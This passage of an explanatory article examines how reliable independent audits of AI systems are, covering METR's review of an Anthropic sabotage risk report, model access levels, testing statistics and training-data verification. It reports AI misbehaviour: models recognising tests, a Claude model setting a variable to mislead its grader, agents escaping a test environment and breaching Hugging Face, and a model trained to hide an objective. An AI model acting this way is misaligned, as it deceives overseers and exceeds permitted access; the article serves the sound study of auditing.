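# How reliable are independent audits of AI systems, from training to deployment?

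## What an independent AI audit is and what makes one reliable

In an independent audit of an AI system, a body that neither built the system nor depends on the result examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. Much of the early work concerned software for sensitive decisions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems and found that about a third dealt with healthcare and an eighth with hiring. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) came to auditing later. In December 2026 the White House said that AI labs would hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, with a deadline of 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors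 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Three months earlier, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) had reported that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People in the AI field use "audit" loosely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the older vocabulary of product testing, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. So someone has to specify the requirements before the audit begins.

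That last condition separates an audit from an evaluation, which is a test that measures what a model does, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly or how often it refuses a dangerous request. An auditor may use the same results but must also decide what standard to apply and whether the results meet it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a third activity, verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. The frontier audit it describes combines evaluation and verification, and requires deep access to information that the company does not publish.

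Certification is a third party's statement, which may follow an audit, that the requirements are met. When a company makes that statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is an oversight body's statement that the certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. Assurance is the broadest term. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for all the ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy, including the developer's own work. Usage varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" for an examination of both the technology and the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both kinds of examination.

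An audit's reliability depends as much on who conducts it as on what they do. In a first-party review, the company examines itself. In a second-party review, someone with an interest as a user, such as a purchaser or a consumer group, does the work. A third-party reviewer is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a review by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. The same standard distinguishes independence (freedom from another's control) from impartiality (freedom from bias). An auditor can easily be independent without being impartial, for instance if it hopes for repeat business.

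### One audit from start to finish

In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed a document in which the AI company Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows most of the steps in an audit.

An audit normally begins with a contract. Brundage and colleagues want the contract to define the scope, the objectives and the auditor's responsibilities, and they want payment not to depend on the findings. The contract should also settle who controls publication. METR's terms for a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI illustrate what can be negotiated. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) reported that none had editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*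 (2026) says there is no established template for that process.

Anthropic's own document set the scope of the Opus 4.6 review. It described eight ways a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models and the model copying itself out of the company's control. It then made four general claims about why the risk was low. The review did not cover other kinds of harm because they were outside the document's scope.

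Anthropic gave METR the unredacted document, a draft of an internal critique of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR added public research and its own measurements of the model's abilities. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks on which it trains the model) for incentives to seek power, and METR at first rated the information about this scan as a significant issue. Anthropic then supplied more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, which staff had given a basic check by hand. METR lowered the issue to minor. METR also learned from Anthropic's answers that an experiment on the model's skill at completing hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the skill and slightly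 more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR then rated each claim on how clear the evidence was, how rigorous the reasoning was and how far METR agreed with it. It agreed with the headline conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant issues in the reasoning for it. One of the four general claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was uncertain about this because the model might recognise that it was being tested. It also objected that the main evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

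The last step was publication. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its document, and METR judged whether each removal was justified and whether it hid anything material. METR broadly accepted all five removals, though it thought Anthropic could safely release some information from one passage. METR (2026) published two reviews, one for each draft it received.

This was a review of a written argument, supported by some independent measurement, and METR took a good deal on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2025) among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

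### What there is to examine at each stage

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An auditor of this stage examines the training data, the code and settings, the checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training) and the logs of computing power, which the auditor can compare with the training runs that the company declares. The company holds nearly all of these records. Because they describe training that has already finished, there may be nothing left to inspect if engineers kept no log.

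Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. At this stage, an auditor can put questions to the model and get answers. The system that answers users includes the model's weights, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, the sampling settings, the safety filters and sometimes a routing rule that decides which of several models handles a request. Changing any of these may change the system's behaviour. The access list in *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes two versions of the model, one with every safeguard switched on, as users encounter it, and one with few safeguards, to show what happens if the safeguards fail.

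Evidence gathered after deployment covers what happened to the people the system affected, incidents and complaints, and what the company has updated since. Much of it belongs to users, or to the hospitals and employers that run the system, and the developer may never see it. Earlier conclusions also go out of date at this stage. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-moving things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. They also propose that every audit list its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for its conclusion to hold. METR asked for one in the Opus 4.6 case, because part of Anthropic's argument would be much weaker if another major AI developer began to use Claude at scale with poorer safeguards.

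### How to tell whether an audit is reliable

An auditor can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm about one that does not exist. How much a clean report is worth depends on both rates, and also on how likely the fault was to begin with. Write *p* for the chance of a fault before the audit, *m* for the share of faulty systems that the auditor passes, and *f* for the share of sound systems that the auditor wrongly flags. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a fault remains after a clean report:

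$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault (*p* = 20%), and an auditor wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The auditor passes the other 760 sound systems. If the auditor misses 30% of faulty systems, 60 of those also pass, so 60 of 820 clean reports are wrong, or about 7%. If the auditor misses 80%, 160 of 920 clean reports are wrong, so a clean report lowers the probability of a serious fault only from 20% to about 17%.

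The second auditor's reports of a fault are also less reliable. The first auditor flags 140 faulty systems and 40 sound ones, so 78% of its fault reports are correct. The second flags 40 of each, so only 50% are correct. Reliability also depends on how common the fault is. If half of all systems had it, even the better auditor's clean report would leave a 24% chance that the fault was there.

These rates are illustrative. To measure a real miss rate, somebody needs systems whose faults are already known, because researchers planted them or because they came to light later, and an ordinary engagement supplies neither. A more practical check is whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Raw agreement flatters them, since two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which *CUAAudit* (2026) applies to AI models that judge whether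 a software agent has finished its task, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Auditors can disagree simply because some are stricter than others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three AI models audited the same 300 solutions to science problems, looking for correct answers that relied on improper shortcuts. Two flagged about 26% of the solutions, and the third flagged 46%. Auditors with those two rates would agree on about half the cases by chance. Even if the stricter auditor flagged everything the other did, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, could not exceed about 0.6. Auditing a company is much messier than checking the reasoning in a solution, so human audit teams could easily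 agree less than these models did.

Agreement between auditors is weaker evidence when they share a blind spot. If a system has a 20% chance of having a fault and each auditor misses 30% of faults, one clean report lowers that chance to about 7%. A second clean report lowers it to about 2% if the auditors' errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 7% if they make the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that the judgments of nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

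A reliable audit also needs construct validity, meaning that its test measures what it claims to measure. Agreement between auditors doesn't establish this, because they will also agree if they all run the same bad test. In the science-problem study, cases where the AI auditor and human experts disagreed showed that the AI was grading whether a solution looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether its author had carried out the crucial steps. If a frontier model recognises a test, the results may reflect how it behaves with testers rather than with ordinary users. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a non-profit lab, in which models changed their behaviour depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI-lab employees.

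### Four ways an audit can fail

When an AI system causes harm and people ask where the auditors were, the answer is usually one of these:

1. No independent audit took place. Nobody looked, or the company reviewed itself and used the word anyway. Davis and colleagues note that independent oversight is often absent from practices that go by the name of AI audits.
2. The audit was too narrow, and the fault lay outside what the auditor examined. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, which mandated audits but apparently scoped them too tightly to change much of what employers did. Narrowness is common: Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system.
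3. The conclusion was wrong. The auditor examined the right thing and still missed the fault, or reported one that was not there.
4. The audit found the fault and nobody acted. This is not inevitable, since British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks at the public evidence on how companies respond.

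Readers tend to take a clean report on one component as clearing the whole system, so a rule is needed to tell a narrow audit from a wrong one. The simplest rule is to ask where the fault was. If the auditor never examined that part, the audit was too narrow, even if its summary covers the whole system. The audit was also too narrow if the fault came from an update made after it. The clean-report formula applies only to faults the auditor looked for, and the probability of any other fault is the same after the audit as before.

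## What the auditor can see and how much testing is enough

Whether an auditor misses a fault depends partly on the evidence they get, which the audited company usually decides. Most of the dispute over evidence is about access to the model itself, but the number of queries, the time allowed and access to the company's internal records also matter.

### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a fault exists, and the auditor can estimate how often it occurs in a given set of queries, but black-box testing is a poor way to show that a fault is absent. The extent of black-box access also varies considerably. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to cover options such as switching off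 safety filters, reading the model's written-out reasoning and querying a version without refusal training. An auditor can use that last version to tell whether the model is unable to do something dangerous or merely declines to.

Intermediate ("grey-box") access adds some internal information. This might include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. If the dangerous answer is a single word, the auditor can read its probability from one query instead of repeating the question hundreds of times. The auditor might also see some activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it computes. Charnock and colleagues also include basic fine-tuning at this level, which means training the model further on the auditor's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

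White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the model would change the output. Software can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt make failure more likely, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly to look for failures that no test prompt triggered.

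Even the weights don't show how the company built the model or how it uses it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to the code, training data, methods, deployment details and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. It helps auditors decide what to test. If they learn that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to test for. If they learn that the company has already tested one danger thoroughly, they can spend their time on another. Even a yes-or-no answer about internal results can help. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

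Interviews show how far a company follows its written policies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to learn who is responsible for what, how staff produce the safety documents and what incentives the writers had. An interview may reveal a habit of cutting corners that nobody would write down, but an auditor still needs logs or decision records to check what people say.

### The argument over black-box access

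When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models had been black-box, and little more than summaries of them had been published. Their main objection to such audits is that a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. This tends to miss failures with odd triggers, such as a backdoor (a hidden cue that switches on bad behaviour) or a string of apparent gibberish that defeats the safety training. A human tester would almost never think of such a string, but gradient-based software can find one. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a black-box system is free of a fault.

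An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one with a good filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much either, because the explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Black-box testing can only collect examples where it didn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not using that information. This inference is only as reliable as the classifier, and Casper and colleagues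 accept that such methods are immature.

In one of their examples, researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box access to an open model, then tried them on the closed models. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also means that an auditor can sometimes use them on a similar open model when the company refuses access to its own.

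Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum. They argue that it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works on any type of model and lets the auditor explore situations that haven't come up yet, with less risk than deeper access. They also say that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if a model can recognise a test, or if the company serves its users a different version. Casper and colleagues only partly disagree with Cen and Alur, who leave open when an audit needs more than the minimum. Casper and colleagues say that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

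Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access. A leak could give away trade secrets or help an attacker, and even fairly modest access can be enough, since outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, that supervising evaluators takes staff time, and that a long evaluation may delay a release. Casper and colleagues suggest a less creditable motive, that deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. Companies' worry about trade secrets also extends to what auditors write. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

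Most of the risk of leaks looks manageable. A company can let auditors run white-box tools on its own servers without letting them copy the weights, although the interface is hard to design because some innocent-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Newer tools are designed to keep the company's model and the auditor's tests secret from each other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried this on secure hardware, but only with small systems not in commercial use. No safeguard will ease a company's fear of embarrassment, since part of an auditor's job is to find careless risk management.

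### How many queries are enough?

Suppose an auditor sends *n* queries and the system handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *q* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 queries without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs about 4,700 queries to support the same conclusion. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million queries without a failure. For a popular product, 1 in 1,000 may be a very weak standard. A service that answers 10 million queries a day and fails on 1 in 2,000 would meet it and still fail 5,000 times a day.

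The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of real use. If 1% of real conversations are in a language that the test leaves out, and the system fails in a tenth of those, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, yet the auditor could send 3 million queries without seeing a failure. The assumption fails completely with attackers, because someone who finds a prompt that causes a failure can use it as often as they like.

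Comparing two groups takes more data than people tend to expect. If a hiring tool recommends a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ men and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ women, the standard error of the gap between them is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 100 people in each group and both rates near one half, the standard error of the gap between the rates is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. An auditor who finds that the tool recommends 55% of the men and 45% of the women cannot rule out that the true gap is zero. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 770 people per group, and cutting it to 1 point takes about 19,000. The error is smaller when the rates are close to 0 or 1.

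### When access can replace data, and when it can't

None of that arithmetic requires access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when such access is more useful than extra queries. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe). At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or log-probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

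The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards a large fairness gap between two groups and others towards a small one. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group. Larger probes cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the error by 4 to 10 points. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs.

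Compute helps here partly because of how the probe was designed. At 100 queries, the probe's input was 5,450 numbers, but the three smallest parameter budgets allowed it only one or two neurons per layer. An ordinary auditor could subtract one average from the other with very little computation.

In the second task, a simulated developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute had the opposite prediction but similar confidence, to look plausible. The probe had to pick out the false responses from 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

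When the probe had only the final prediction, it scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had, so in this task more data could not replace access. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely helped.

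How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an easier version, the simulated developer chose the closest input with the opposite prediction and did not match the confidence. The auditor then needed only the raw score to detect the substitutes almost perfectly, because they were unusually close to the classifier's dividing line.

**Lies by language models.** The third task used four real models with downloadable weights: Mistral-Small-3.1 24B, Gemma-3 27B, Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, and was sometimes told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction, and its training set ranged from 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

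The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes. The table gives average scores for the largest probe.

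| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well | 3,000 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

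The two middle columns compare having more transcripts with having access to the hidden layer. On Mistral, thirty times as many transcripts more than made up for the missing layer. The two were about equal on Gemma, the layer was slightly better on Llama, and nothing came close to the layer on Qwen. An auditor who relied on the Mistral results when negotiating would ask for too little access to Qwen.

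The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user with harmful aims, or misdescribed their own character. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong multiple-choice answers, Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. Extra training data made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, and for some models extra access also lowered performance. Perhaps the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. An auditor using such a probe could become more confident with each transcript without getting better at finding the lies that matter.

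### How far the small classifiers resemble a real audit

Goyal and colleagues used synthetic classifiers in the first two tasks so they would know the right answers and could measure the probe's errors. Their results are good evidence for points that should hold at any size, for instance that an auditor can estimate a fairness gap from outputs, and that an auditor can't detect a well-matched substitute from a final prediction alone.

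These results are weak evidence about how much testing is enough. The finding that returns level off after about 100 queries comes from networks with five inputs and three small hidden layers, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a lender's credit model or a chatbot. The probe also had advantages that no auditor has. It trained on more than a thousand similar models whose faults were already known, and in the fairness task its queries came from the same population for which the researchers had defined the gap. The published trade-off curves show the best of 64 runs, but an auditor wouldn't know which run was best. On the other hand, a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve.

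This study also defines compute unusually narrowly, as the size of a probe. That has little to do with the compute needed to run a frontier model on long tasks, or to try many ways of drawing out a dangerous ability, so the small gains from compute here don't justify giving frontier auditors less of it. Evidence from language models on other audit questions is still limited, although Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed.

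### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and trust in the company. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible when (authors' view, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with output scores and optional safety filters; some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | Now |
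| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; computing records; full safety documents; interviews across teams | Months at least | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; any relevant member of staff | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
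| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and can state that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular one. They would miss any deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and could catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is for cases, such as a treaty between rival states, where the audited party may be cheating with great skill and resources.

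Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how many faults an auditor misses at each. A single set of levels also suits some questions poorly. An auditor with black-box access and 20,000 well-chosen queries per group can measure a fairness gap very precisely, and white-box access would add little. Yet the same black-box access would be useless against the manipulation in the second experiment. Goyal and colleagues propose that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each audit question. That seems sensible for narrow questions, but the levels are more useful for deciding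 how far to trust a whole company.

Recent outside evaluations have often been shorter than recommended. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

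## Auditing how a model was trained

A finished model's weights contain no list of what went into them, so an auditor of training works mostly from the developer's records. The auditor has to establish which data the developer used, whether it had the right to use them, what was missing from them, what behaviour the training rewarded, and whether test questions leaked into the data. These findings are of little use unless the records describe the model the company actually produced.

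### Which data, with what rights and gaps

Auditors usually start with the dataset's documentation, which should give the source of each part, when the developer collected it, the licence or consent that covers it, and how engineers filtered it. They then draw documents at random from the dataset and trace each one to its claimed source. They should also start from purchase invoices or web-crawling logs and check that the documentation mentions what the company collected, because sampling a dataset can't reveal a source that the company left out before handing it over.

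The arithmetic for sampling training documents is the same as for test queries. An auditor who checks 3,000 random documents and finds a valid licence for every one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 lack one. In a dataset of a billion documents, nearly a million could still lack a valid licence. Sampling also can't settle whether a research licence covers a commercial product, which is a legal question.

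Gaps in the training data are harder to find because the records don't exist. A company that trains a hiring tool on its past employees has no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The auditor has to compare the dataset with the people the system will affect, group by group. The auditor also has to check what the labels measure, because a health algorithm may learn to predict how much patients cost instead of how ill they are.

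### Whether test questions leaked

If test questions get into the training data (contamination), a model can score well by recalling the answers. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, and a fifth of the questions leaked. If it gets every leaked question right, its score rises to 68%.

An auditor who has the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and it raises false alarms when a question quotes a well-known passage. An auditor without the data can compare scores on published questions with scores on newly written ones, but making the two sets equally hard is difficult.

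Auditors can also use the order of the questions to check whether a model trained on a test file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should give it about the same probability as any shuffled order. When the auditor compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, the published order should be the most probable only 1 time in 100 by chance. This test requires log-probabilities, and it detects only copies that kept the questions in sequence.

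Prevention is more dependable than detection. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test material. If the developer changes the weights afterwards, they will no longer match the commitment. The auditor still has to write new questions, because the model may already have been trained on public ones.

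### What the training rewarded

Much of a modern language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person or software scores the attempts. The scoring rule may reward something slightly different from what its designers wanted. An auditor needs the scoring code, the instructions for human raters and a sample of high-scoring attempts to check for this.

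Scores alone can mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, then set a variable stating that it had used none. The researchers' tool for reading the model's activations suggested that it meant the variable to mislead whoever graded the task. In a toy experiment, the researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

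### Whether the records match the model

A developer with something to hide could hand over records of a different training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to catch this. The developer hands over a "training transcript", which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would be the obvious test, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Their cheaper procedure works roughly as follows:

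1. Before training, the developer computes a number from the exact contents of the dataset and uses it to set both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document would give a completely different order. This makes it very hard to find an innocent-looking dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model.
2. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints and looks for sudden jumps.
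3. The auditor checks that each checkpoint shows signs of memorising the data that supposedly came just before it.
4. The auditor retrains a few segments, starting from one checkpoint and using the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the auditor has to choose a tolerance. A tight one causes false alarms and a loose one lets fraud through.

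The memorisation check relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues found in language models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

On average, the measured effect of training on a piece of data, *d*, peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then fades. If there is no peak at the point where *d* appears in the training transcript, the model probably didn't train on it then. Testing 1% of the data was enough in the experiments, and the new checks used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining.

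Researchers tested the check by simulating several frauds on a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. When they faked checkpoints by blending two real ones, the memorisation peaks seen in real checkpoints disappeared. The check could also distinguish an honest segment of training from one that had skipped 5% of its data.

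Undeclared extra data are a bigger problem, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test for. Adding 5% of computer code to one segment caused a visible jump in the weights, which retraining confirmed. Without such a jump, the auditor has to choose segments at random. In the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments, an auditor who retrains two has a 76% chance of picking at least one altered segment if the developer tampered with nine, but only an 11% chance if the developer tampered with one.

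The method can expose wholesale fraud but misses small additions, and Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data aren't known in advance. This is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know what a current model was rewarded for.

### What has followed since 2023

Cryptographers have tried to replace these statistical checks with proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to a dataset in advance and then proves that each training step used only permitted data. The scheme updates only a small part of the model to keep the proofs manageable. Proving a full training run would still take far too long. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition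 network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, and each GPT-2 step involves much more computation than a VGG-11 step.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove only that a fixed checkpoint gets a particular score on the auditor's material. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove and under half a second to verify. The proof is useful to an auditor who can't see the weights, but it shows nothing about which data the developer used.

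Tamper-evident logs are a less expensive way to audit training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links each training step's documents and weights in a chain, so that an auditor can detect later changes. The checks do not establish that the training ran as recorded, so a developer who wrote false entries from the start could pass them.

The model itself may provide some independent evidence of how it was trained. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that language models keep a detectable trace of the order of their training data, even in the text they generate. An auditor who has the recorded order of a training run's data might be able to check whether a model came from that run without seeing its weights.

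### The search for a hidden objective

Even accurate training records don't show what a model learned. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that researchers had trained a model to pursue and conceal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective, which was to do whatever it predicted a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) would score highly. The first stage of training included documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

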